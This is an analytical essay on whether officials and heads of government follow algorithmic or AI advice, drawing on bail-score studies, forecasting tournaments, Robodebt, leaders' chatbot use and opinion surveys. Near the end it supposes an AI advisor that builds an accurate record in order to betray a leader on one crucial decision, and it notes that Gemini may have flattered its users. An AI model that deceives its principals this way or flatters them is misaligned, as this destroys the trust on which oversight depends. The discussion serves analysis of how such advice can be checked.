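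An official can also follow an algorithm only when it confirms what he already thinks, which is called selective adherence. He might follow it in most cases without it ever changing his mind.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which laypeople generally gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But US national security professionals relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

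### Risk scores in American courts

Many American courts give judges a score that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime or fail to appear for trial. A typical score adds up points for things like age and previous convictions. In a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm that made bail decisions in place of judges could have reduced the jail population by 42 per cent with no increase in crime. Judges nearly always still make the final decision.

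In the early 2000s, judges across Virginia began using risk scores when sentencing people for drug offences, theft and fraud. The legislature wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter of non-violent offenders out of prison and jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off for a lenient recommendation. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of the lenient recommendations. They also gave longer sentences to people with high scores, so total incarceration did not fall. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

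Part of the reason was that judges disagreed with the algorithm's aim. Young people reoffend more often, so they received high scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points for young offenders relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4. A judge could believe that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend and still think he deserved a shorter sentence, and a more accurate score would not have changed that. The scores were also not very accurate. Even a model that Stevenson and Doleac built explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending.

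Kentucky offers a rare chance to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Judges there already had access to risk scores when they set bail, the conditions on which an arrested person can leave jail before trial. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation to release defendants with low or moderate scores without requiring money. Judges could override it by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Some judges had probably ignored the scores until the law required judges to consider them. After allowing for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the cut-off for recommending release.

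The recommendation gave judges no information about a defendant that they didn't already have from his score. Albright's explanation is that judges could blame the legislature's recommendation if a released defendant committed a crime.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge who demands money bail has a 50 per cent chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which would bring the judge 1 unit of criticism. If he instead releases a defendant who then commits a crime, he receives 5 units. He will demand bail whenever he thinks the chance of a crime is above 10 per cent (0.5 × 1 ÷ 5). If some of the blame falls on the recommendation, reducing the 5 units to 3, he will demand bail only when the chance is above 17 per cent, so he becomes more lenient even though his estimate of each defendant's risk hasn't changed.

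A similar explanation may apply in Virginia, which used risk scores to allow longer sentences for the highest-risk sex offenders. Average sentences for sex offenders fell instead, and Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges who wanted to be lenient. These results support Carl Shulman's suggestion that politicians could use an AI's advice to deflect blame. But Kentucky's judges were following a recommendation that elected legislators had put into law, and an AI company's product might give a politician less protection.

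Giving judges cover did not achieve everything the legislators wanted. In a brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reported that the share of Kentucky's low- and moderate-risk defendants who left jail before trial rose only from 63 to 67 per cent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Within a couple of years, the share was lower than before the reform. This is compatible with Albright's larger effect, which concerned whether judges demanded money, because some defendants released without payment would otherwise have paid to leave jail. Albright also found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk.

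Judges have reason to be cautious about releasing defendants. Stevenson and Doleac note the common belief that voters punish a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but may not notice when a judge jails someone harmless. Kentucky elects its judges, and Virginia's legislature appoints and reappoints them. In New Jersey the governor appoints them, and two successive governors supported bail reform. Jail populations there fell sharply after the reform, which included risk scores but also changed other parts of the bail system.

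*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges apparently followed the algorithm more when its advice was politically safe.

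### Were the judges right to overrule the algorithm?

A judge may have information that the algorithm lacks, so overruling it is not necessarily a mistake. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this with 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overruled 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

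A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends will usually see more misconduct, even if he is very good at telling who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They could not observe how detained people would have behaved if released, but the court assigned judges to cases more or less by chance, so they could estimate this from the records of more lenient judges.

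On average, the judges' decisions raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by tossing a coin. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, which the algorithm did not consider, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

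A skilled person working with an algorithm can therefore do better than the algorithm alone. But the better judges had about as much experience as the others and overruled the algorithm about as often, so a judge would find it hard to know which group he was in. A president has the same problem, and winning an election may have made him overconfident in his own judgement.

### Dutch officials and police officers

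Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias and selective adherence. The first two had 605 and 904 participants from the general public, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants made decisions about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and told others that it came from a human expert.

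None of the experiments found automation bias, since participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second experiment did find selective adherence. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, officials can learn to resist a bias after a public failure, though the experiment could not show how long the effect lasts.

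Dutch police officers behaved more like the participants in the second experiment. In *Just like I thought* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 officers descriptions of a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, a mock AI system predicted the offender's escape routes and recommended one of two places to intercept him. Officers trusted and followed the advice when it matched their professional intuition, and trusted it less when it didn't. Explaining the recommendation made no difference.

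The officers had no track record by which to judge the system, so they were not necessarily wrong to trust their intuition. Ignoring an algorithm can also prevent harm. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that staff on an American child-abuse hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. But officers who accept only the advice they already agree with gain little from a system, even when its advice is better than their own judgment.

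Explanations also had little benefit in a later study of predictive policing. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested written explanations, visual ones and a combination of the two on retired police officers and members of the public. The combination made the retired officers trust the system more, but their decisions did not improve. A language model may work better than these fixed explanations because it can answer objections.

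Some experiments with language models are more encouraging. In a 2025 paper, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six events with help from a chatbot. Those given a chatbot that made numerical forecasts were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than those given a weaker chatbot that did not. Most participants had little reason to care which answer was right, so they are a poor guide to how a minister would respond when a policy depends on the forecast.

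### Forecasts that few policymakers used

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation, or ACE. Over four years, teams estimated the probability of events such as a leader losing office or a country leaving the eurozone. IARPA scored them with a measure called the Brier score, which in its simplest form is

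(probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 90 per cent chance to something that happens scores 0.01, while one who says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whether or not it happens. Averaging scores over hundreds of questions shows which forecasters are consistently better.

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, easily won IARPA's forecasting tournament. It recruited thousands of volunteers, trained them briefly in probability, put some of them in teams and gave more weight to forecasts from people with good records. According to Tetlock, it beat IARPA's control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second, after which IARPA stopped funding the other teams. The project's best volunteers, whom it called superforecasters, remained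 unusually accurate from year to year.

The intelligence agencies also had their own prediction market, in which staff with access to secret information bet play money on similar questions. In one comparison, the Good Judgment Project's best method was about a third more accurate than this market. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin argue that much of the gap came from how the project combined its forecasts, so the comparison doesn't prove that amateurs know more than analysts.

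Neither the tournament nor the internal market changed policy much. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz interviewed national security professionals to find out why the agencies had not made crowd forecasts a regular part of their reports. The main obstacles they identified were that the forecasts threatened the position of people who wrote traditional analysis, decision-makers showed little interest in probabilities, and many officials didn't know what the forecasting platforms could do. More accurate forecasts would not have directly removed any of these obstacles, although information and training could address the last.

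Decision-makers also complained, reasonably, that a forecast alone was not enough to choose a policy. A president who learns that a government has a 30 per cent chance of falling by December still needs to know how sanctions or aid would change that chance. Such conditional forecasts are harder to score because only one of the policies will be tried. An AI advisor could go beyond a crowd's bare probability by explaining its forecasts and comparing policies. The American experience is therefore weaker evidence about leaders than it first appears. Most of them never had to decide whether to believe a crowd forecast, because the forecasts were not in the material they read.

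Britain tried again in April 2020 with Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform for government staff. The Economist reported a year later that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it. These figures show that officials are willing to forecast, but not whether ministers use their forecasts.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, planned a Policy Analysis Market in which traders would bet on political and economic events in the Middle East. On 28 July 2003 Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced it as a way to profit from terrorism and assassination, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before it had produced any forecasts. The market was politically indefensible, partly because its website had used an assassination as an example of something to bet on, but nobody had shown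 that it would be inaccurate.

### Robodebt

Governments sometimes trust automation too readily. From 2015 Australia used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to identify overpaid welfare recipients. It divided each person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

This method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. His income averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would count him as earning that much while he was on benefits, and the government would demand money back. He would have to find old payslips to disprove the debt. The government eventually conceded that it had no legal basis for such debts, which it had claimed from more than 400,000 people.

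The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in July 2023 that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. The proposal sent to cabinet did not disclose this. A law firm gave similar advice in 2018, but the department left it as a draft. The government ended the practice only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

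Automation bias explains little of this, because senior officials had specific warnings that the system was wrong. They chose it over human experts because they expected it to save a lot of money and ministers wanted to look tough on welfare fraud. A government might adopt an AI advisor just as quickly if the AI produced the results that ministers wanted.

A government that controls an algorithm can also change the advice it gives. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used an algorithm to help decide whether to release people it had arrested. After the algorithm stopped recommending release, the release rate fell by half, according to a study by Hausman (2024) that Albright cites. The algorithm's predictions changed at the same time, so the change in recommendations may not explain the whole fall.

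### From routine cases to a leader's decisions

Accuracy alone changed little in these cases. Virginia's judges put their own idea of justice ahead of the score, and better forecasts did not appear in intelligence reports. Kentucky's judges did respond to a recommendation, but it gave them political cover and no new information. An AI advisor would probably need similar support from rules and incentives to influence officials much.

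Such support is easier to arrange for judges and police officers than for heads of government. A legislature can tell judges what to do with a low score, and a police chief can require officers to explain why they ignored a recommendation. A president has no superior to set such rules. His political allies might shield him from some of the blame for following the advice, but they may want him to reject it.

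Junior officials can also learn from repetition. Suppose an AI advisor is right 90 per cent of the time and a human advisor 70 per cent. Over 100 cases, the AI will be right about 90 times, which the human advisor would almost never match. A leader who makes five major decisions learns much less. The AI has a 59 per cent chance of being right on all five (0.9⁵) and the human advisor 17 per cent (0.7⁵), so the AI is only about three and a half times as likely to have a perfect record. The leader also may not find out for years whether a decision was right.

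Leaders also have better excuses than judges for overruling an algorithm. A bail judge sees much the same information as the algorithm, but a prime minister may know things it doesn't, such as a private promise to an ally or a split in the cabinet. Sometimes this will be a good reason to reject the advice. He could tell a superhuman advisor about it and ask again, which nobody can do with a risk score, but he would have to be willing to let the answer change his mind.

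## Leaders who consult chatbots and what the public thinks

Some heads of government now consult AI on their own initiative, unlike judges and police officers, who use algorithms because a legislature or an employer has told them to. Outsiders mostly learn about this from what the politicians choose to reveal, so the known cases are better evidence about the politics of consulting an AI than about how often its answers change a decision.

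### Sweden's prime minister

In 2025 Ulf Kristersson, the prime minister of Sweden, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he often asked ChatGPT and a French chatbot, Le Chat, for a second opinion. He wanted to know what others had done and "should we think the complete opposite?" PC Gamer's *'We didn't vote for ChatGPT'* describes the reaction. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, warned that a leader who relies on AI for simple things may come to trust it too much, and added that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. A spokesperson said Kristersson never gave the chatbots sensitive information. Another critic replied that American technology companies would end up with small clues from which a competent analyst could work out the government's strategic thinking. An editorial in Dagens industri defended Kristersson, arguing that he of course understood he could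 not trust the answers.

Asking a chatbot whether the opposite might be true is a sensible habit even if its answers are unreliable, because it takes little effort and can bring up a consideration that a prime minister's staff have missed or would rather not mention. In the remarks PC Gamer quotes, Kristersson describes how he asks for advice but does not say whether he has ever acted on it.

A more reliable AI would address Dignum's worry about overconfidence. Her objection that nobody voted for ChatGPT applies to any AI, however wise, but nobody votes for a prime minister's civil servants either. Swedes may accept civil servants because they work for the Swedish state, whereas ChatGPT belongs to a foreign company.

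### President Lee and Gemini

South Korea replaced its prosecutors' office in October 2026 with two new bodies, the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service. On 20 October the investigation agency's first head, Kim Ji-yong, attended a cabinet meeting chaired by President Lee Jae Myung. Opposition politicians objected that the agency might one day have to investigate the president or his ministers. Lee had been on trial over corruption allegations until the courts halted the cases when he took office. Kim's attendance also broke with custom. No prosecutor general had attended a cabinet meeting in the 25 years from 2000, according to government records reported by the broadcaster SBS.

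The next day Lee published a post on X headed "I asked Gemini", which included the answer from Google's chatbot but not the question he had asked. United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese news site, reproduced the full text. Much of the answer summarizes the law. The constitution places executive power in a government headed by the president. The Government Organization Act lets him direct and supervise the heads of all central agencies, and allows the heads of important agencies to attend cabinet and speak about their work. But the answer also dismisses the critics' position as unconstitutional sophistry and calls it dangerous to put investigators and prosecutors beyond democratic control.

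Gemini was right that the law permits attendance. Kim, Kwak and Ban (2026) checked the act for the newspaper Seoul Shinmun and found no legal obstacle. They also quoted Han Sang-hee, an emeritus professor of law at Konkuk University, who said the president could lawfully invite the agency's head but that custom made it undesirable, because cabinet meetings expose an investigator to political influence. Gemini's answer, as Lee posted it, did not mention this concern.

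The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* recounts how opposition politicians then asked Gemini their own questions. Kim Jae-won of the People Power Party, the main opposition party, asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the neutrality of investigations, and Gemini answered that it could create that impression. Yoon Sang-hyun, also of the party, told a parliamentary hearing that Gemini had called regular attendance inappropriate. Na Kyung-won, another of its lawmakers, posted a similar answer and accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". The party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, reported Gemini's answer that Lee's trials should of course resume. One lawmaker posted an answer from Gemini that it was improper to justify important matters of state by citing Gemini.

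These answers do not necessarily contradict one another, because a practice can be legal and still damage public confidence, which was roughly Professor Han's view. The answer Lee got from Gemini was about what the law allows, while Kim Jae-won had asked how attendance would look, so each could truthfully say that Gemini's answer supported him.

The Bush administration received its agencies' unwelcome judgements about post-war Iraq and neglected them. A politician using a chatbot can avoid receiving unwelcome advice at all by choosing what to ask, and he may not notice that he is doing so. Asking takes only a minute, so his opponents can do the same by the end of the day.

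The wording of the questions may explain the differences, but Gemini may also have flattered each user, or the differences may have been partly random. The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* quotes Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler of the Carnegie Endowment, who note that chatbots can give different answers to identical questions. To separate these explanations, someone would have to ask each of the exact questions from both sides many times, from accounts with no history.

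A better advisor would have told both Lee and his critics that attendance was lawful but broke with a custom meant to protect investigators. Either side could still have posted only half of that answer. If politicians had to publish the question and the complete reply, the public could at least see what had been left out. The two sides would still have disagreed about whether democratic control of investigators matters more than their independence from the president, which the statute cannot settle.

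Lee had wanted the heads of such agencies at cabinet meetings since January, so he was not following Gemini's advice. He was using it to support a position he already held, which Carol Weiss called political use. On 22 October he said he had cited Gemini to show how elementary the critics' mistake was, not because he lacked the answer. His spokesman, Sung Ki-hong, said Lee had only used AI to check facts about the law and, according to OhmyNews, that the policy came from the president's own philosophy and will. Sung's defence fits the legal provisions that Gemini listed, but not the description of an opponent's argument as sophistry, which is not a fact about the law.

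The post did not end the argument, and the president's opponents also began criticizing him for consulting a chatbot. Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of the small Reform Party, asked why the country should not replace the president with Gemini. According to Bae's report for the news agency Newspim, a People Power Party spokesman complained that the president had relied on a chatbot for an important question of law instead of the Constitutional Court or the government's legislation office.

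Kim Ji-yong attended cabinet again on 27 October. Segye Ilbo, a Korean newspaper, reported that Lee, mindful of the controversy, told agency heads they didn't have to come when they were busy and asked Kim to come about once a month. Lee still insisted that attending a public meeting had nothing to do with political neutrality. If he changed his position at all, it was because of the opposition's complaints, which had begun before anyone consulted Gemini.

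Lee is unusually enthusiastic about AI, so he is a poor guide to what other leaders would do. Before he took office, he said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. The Korea Herald's *Lee calls for AI-led fight against fake news* reported that in July 2026 he proposed a government system to find influential false claims and rebut them immediately, and said humans did not necessarily have to do this work. If such a system produced answers like the one he posted in October, it would mix accurate statements of law with attacks on the government's critics.

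Goldhaber hopes that rivals who consult trustworthy AI advisors will come to share an understanding of their situation. In Seoul, the rivals consulted the same AI and came no closer to agreeing. This is only weak evidence against his view, because Gemini is not the kind of advisor he has in mind and the politicians were looking for arguments to use against each other. But governments in an arms race would also have reasons to look for such arguments, and they could use a much better AI to find them.

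### Ministers who abstain and a president who will not say

In response to a freedom of information request made in April 2026, the British government disclosed that neither Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, nor Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had used a chatbot for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025. According to Tech.eu, both use AI privately, and Narayan has used ChatGPT for what he called "core research" and background information. Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT for policy advice and suggestions of podcasts to appear on. A government spokesperson said that ministers direct the work and make the final decisions, "as the public would expect".

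The distinction between private and ministerial use is hard to maintain. A minister who reads about a subject with ChatGPT on Sunday still knows what he learned when he meets his officials on Monday. This could change how he sees a problem without leaving a trace in the department's records, so a freedom of information request would probably not reveal it.

President Donald Trump has said even less. He told reporters on Air Force One in 2026 that he used AI, but when they asked how, he answered, "Well, I don't want to tell you that." Members of Congress have been more open. Tommy Tuberville, a Republican senator, told The Washington Post that during long drives he asks ChatGPT about subjects such as Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the House of Representatives, defended her staff after they accidentally left text generated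 by the chatbot Claude in the summary of a defence bill amendment.

Kristersson and Lee were both criticized for being open, and other leaders may have learned to keep quiet. A leader can follow an AI's advice and present the policy as their own, or ask an aide to reach the same conclusion by other means. Public distrust of AI may therefore affect whether leaders admit to following its advice more than whether they follow it.

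Secrecy would still reduce the value of the advice. Carl Shulman's idea that politicians could deflect blame onto an AI works only if the advice is public and people respect its source. Lee's opponents did not respect the AI, and his office spent the next day explaining that it had mattered little. Secret advice also cannot give rivals the shared understanding that Goldhaber hopes for.

### What people say about AI in political decisions

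Most surveys find that people dislike giving AI power over political decisions but object less when it only advises. König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, asked 1,115 Germans to rate six uses of AI on a five-point scale. Support fell as the AI's authority rose. Only routine administrative work scored above the midpoint. Respondents gave the lowest ratings to AI that makes decisions in place of politicians or stands for election, although about 10 per cent rated these uses at the midpoint or higher.

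People who thought experts should run politics were no keener on AI than others, although König had expected them to be. Respect for human experts may therefore not carry over to an AI that knows more than they do. People strongly committed to liberal democracy, meaning open competition between different views and the right to keep contesting decisions, were more opposed than others to letting AI replace politicians. Their views on AI that only assists politicians did not differ much from other people's.

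Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, asked 990 people in the United Kingdom and 2,117 in Japan two questions in November 2024. One was about AI that supports members of parliament "to take better decisions", and the other was about "AI or robots" that take decisions for politicians. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support).

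| Use of AI | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Helping members of parliament decide | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| Deciding instead of politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Almost half of the British respondents gave the lowest score to AI that helps politicians, and nearly four in five gave that score to AI that replaces them. The difference between the two uses was much smaller in Japan. A British government that wanted to let an AI decide policy by itself, as some defenders of the argument for waiting might propose, would face far more opposition than one that only wanted the AI's advice.

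The British figure for advice is striking because the question stated that the decisions would be better. Respondents may not have believed this, or may have thought that better decisions were not worth the loss of human judgement. The survey cannot separate these reasons, and a superhuman advisor could remove only the first by building a good record. Pickering and colleagues also excluded people who answered "don't know" or skipped a question needed for the analysis. This removed about a quarter of the British sample, so many people may have no settled opinion.

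Views of AI in general predicted the answers better than age, education or politics did. In Britain, support for AI that helps politicians was 0.23 points higher for each extra point of agreement, on a seven-point scale, that AI has many beneficial uses. The difference between the two ends of that scale would be about 1.4 points (6 × 0.23), enough to take the average person from clear opposition to around the midpoint or above. People might accept AI in parliament if they came to see it as useful in their own lives. But this is a correlation, and whatever makes some people optimistic about AI may also make them relaxed about who uses it.

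*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports three British studies that found a similar preference for AI that advises rather than decides. Participants wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts. They also thought AI was more suitable for decisions with little ideological content. Danish councillors misread evidence most often when it related to their ideology, so voters may be least willing to accept AI advice on the subjects where politicians most need it.

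Surveys by IE University, in Spain, seem to show the opposite. The university reported in 2021 that about half of Europeans approved of replacing members of parliament with AI, from about 45 per cent in Germany and the Netherlands to 65 per cent in Spain. König explains that the question asked whether people wanted to reduce the number of parliamentarians and give those seats to an AI. Someone who was fed up with politicians could have agreed just to have fewer of them.

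### When the question is about a particular decision

People may be more tolerant of AI when they can see what it is for. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) reports a 2022 experiment with 1,205 Germans on where to build wind turbines. Some read that an AI had proposed the sites using technical data and information about local opinion, and others that a council of citizens had proposed them. In both versions, officials had to approve the final choice.

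Participants thought ordinary people had slightly less influence when the AI made the proposals, with an average rating of about 2.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the citizens' council. They rated the two procedures about equally on fairness, on whether the turbines would be built, and on whether they accepted the decision. The small difference in perceived influence may have had little to do with AI, since the council was set up to give citizens a say. Lünich and colleagues point out that the gap might have been smaller in a comparison with ordinary planning procedures.

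The researchers contrast this result with a German survey in which only about 15 per cent of people favoured using AI in political decisions. People asked about "AI in politics" may imagine a machine in charge, while the wind-power scenario described an AI with a limited task and an official who could reject its advice. Two of the same researchers had found a similar result in 2020 with a scenario about European Union decisions, which people judged about equally fair whether humans made them alone or based them on AI proposals. A government could probably use AI advice on many technical questions without much protest, as long as a person visibly made the decision.

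The wind-power experiment also tested whether an emergency makes AI more acceptable. Half of the participants read a quotation from Germany's economics minister describing energy as a weapon, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Reading it made no detectable difference. Most participants probably already saw energy as a security problem, so the result does not rule out an effect in a new crisis.

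### More efficient government and less control

In the experiments on wind power and the EU, participants judged one decision at a time. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, examined how people feel about a government that hands many tasks to AI. They treated this as delegation, which means giving a task to a better-informed agent whom one cannot fully supervise. Their 1,198 British participants read descriptions of either people or AI handling taxes, welfare benefits and bail risk assessments for the state.

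When the description mentioned only the benefits of AI, such as efficiency, participants' trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. But their sense that they were losing control over important decisions also rose by 0.36 points.

Other participants read about the same benefits and one of three risks: the government might become unable to work without the AI, people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or nobody might be able to see how it reached them. Whichever risk they read about, participants trusted the AI less than human officials. Their sense of lost control was about 5.4, compared with 4.14 with human officials, and roughly two-thirds wanted the government to use less AI.

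Better AI would not necessarily remove these risks. A government is more likely to become dependent on an advisor that is nearly always right, and an advisor that reasons beyond human ability is harder to examine. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success". They may have overstated it, though, because their participants read about the dangers of AI but not about the faults of human officials, who can also be slow, unaccountable and hard to challenge. The tasks were also routine administrative ones, in which an AI acts on individual citizens. People might feel differently about an AI that briefs a president.

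### Would voters punish a leader for listening?

None of these surveys covered superhuman advisors. People answered with the AI of the early 2020s or an imagined one in mind, and the phrase "AI or robots" may have made them think of science fiction. An AI that had correctly predicted several crises might earn a better reputation or frighten people more, and attitudes formed before anyone has seen such a system are a weak guide to which would happen.

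People who dislike AI in politics may not vote against a politician who uses it. Few people choose a candidate for how he gets his advice, and voters may care much more about whether they like the resulting policy. People's stated views on disaster preparedness also seem to differ from how they vote. Distrust of AI would matter most if it made an already unpopular policy lose a leader even more votes, since a leader may reject even perfect advice if following it would lose too many votes.

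A more direct test would tell voters about a politician who received a recommendation and then followed or rejected it. Some voters would read that the recommendation came from an AI and others that it came from human experts, and some would learn that the decision had turned out badly. None of the studies by König, Pickering, Lünich, Wuttke and their colleagues did this. They measured how people feel about AI in government, so they don't show how much support a leader would lose by following an AI's advice or by rejecting it.

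Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader loses 10 points of support if he follows an AI's advice and it proves wrong, because voters blame him for trusting a machine, but only 4 points if he rejects advice that proves right. If the AI is right 60 per cent of the time, he loses 4 points on average by following it (0.4 × 10) and 2.4 by rejecting it (0.6 × 4), so he will reject it. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, he loses 0.5 points by following it and 3.8 by rejecting it. A leader could therefore have reason to follow a sufficiently accurate AI despite a strong public bias against it.

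The example assumes that voters know what the AI recommended. If the leader can keep the advice secret, voters cannot blame him for ignoring it, and the 4-point penalty disappears. He then has no electoral reason to follow the advice, even if the AI is almost always right, unless voters would punish him for the bad result.

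## How a leader could check advice beyond human expertise

A leader may have good reason to follow an AI that is almost always right, but first he has to find out whether it is. He can check a human expert by asking other experts. But if an AI's judgement is better than any person's, no one he asks will be able to follow all of its reasoning.

A leader could have two doubts about an AI's advice. The AI may be mistaken, or it may understand the problem but serve someone else, such as the company that built it or a foreign government that has tampered with it. Evidence that settles one doubt may not settle the other. For example, a record of accurate advice wouldn't prove that the AI is loyal, because an AI that planned to betray the leader once, on the most important decision, would have good reason to give accurate advice until then.

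### Goldman's tests

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson who can't judge a subject can choose between experts who disagree about it. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including degrees and other credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

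Credentials would be much less useful for judging a superhuman advisor. Examiners test candidates on what is already known to the examiners, so no human examiner could certify the part of an AI's judgement that goes beyond his own. The interests behind the advice would still matter. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies that non-profit organisations paid for reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those that drug companies paid for. A leader can find out who built an AI and who profits from its advice without understanding how it works.

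A leader can also sometimes check the answer instead of the advisor. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this approach extremely unpromising with human experts, because their training gives them such an advantage. But some answers are far easier to check than to find. According to *AI #196*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter from late 2026, the AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. The proof was first 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000. People need to check that the first line states the right theorem, but they don't have to follow the rest. A government could similarly test a new vaccine or battery without knowing how an AI had thought of it, but few political decisions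 can be tested this way.

### Track records

Goldman thought an expert's past success might be a layperson's best evidence for deciding whether to trust them. Ordinary people today cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see it. An advisor that keeps giving correct answers before other people can check them must have expertise they lack.

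The number of answers a leader needs depends on how large a difference he wants to detect. Suppose he wants to tell an advisor that is right 90 per cent of the time from one that is right 80 per cent of the time. By the usual statistical standards, he would accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80 per cent chance of finding a real one. These standards correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for how many resolved forecasts he needs from each advisor:

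(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

So the leader needs about 200 answers from each advisor. About 80 would be enough if both advisors answered the same questions and the better one was right whenever the other was. Distinguishing an advisor who is right 99 per cent of the time from one who is right 98 per cent of the time would take about 2,300 answers from each. A government that asked about inflation, elections and border incidents could collect 200 answers in a few months, but a leader who judged his advisors only on five major decisions a year would need 40 years.

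AI systems already have track records on short-term questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. On 5 September an AI became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

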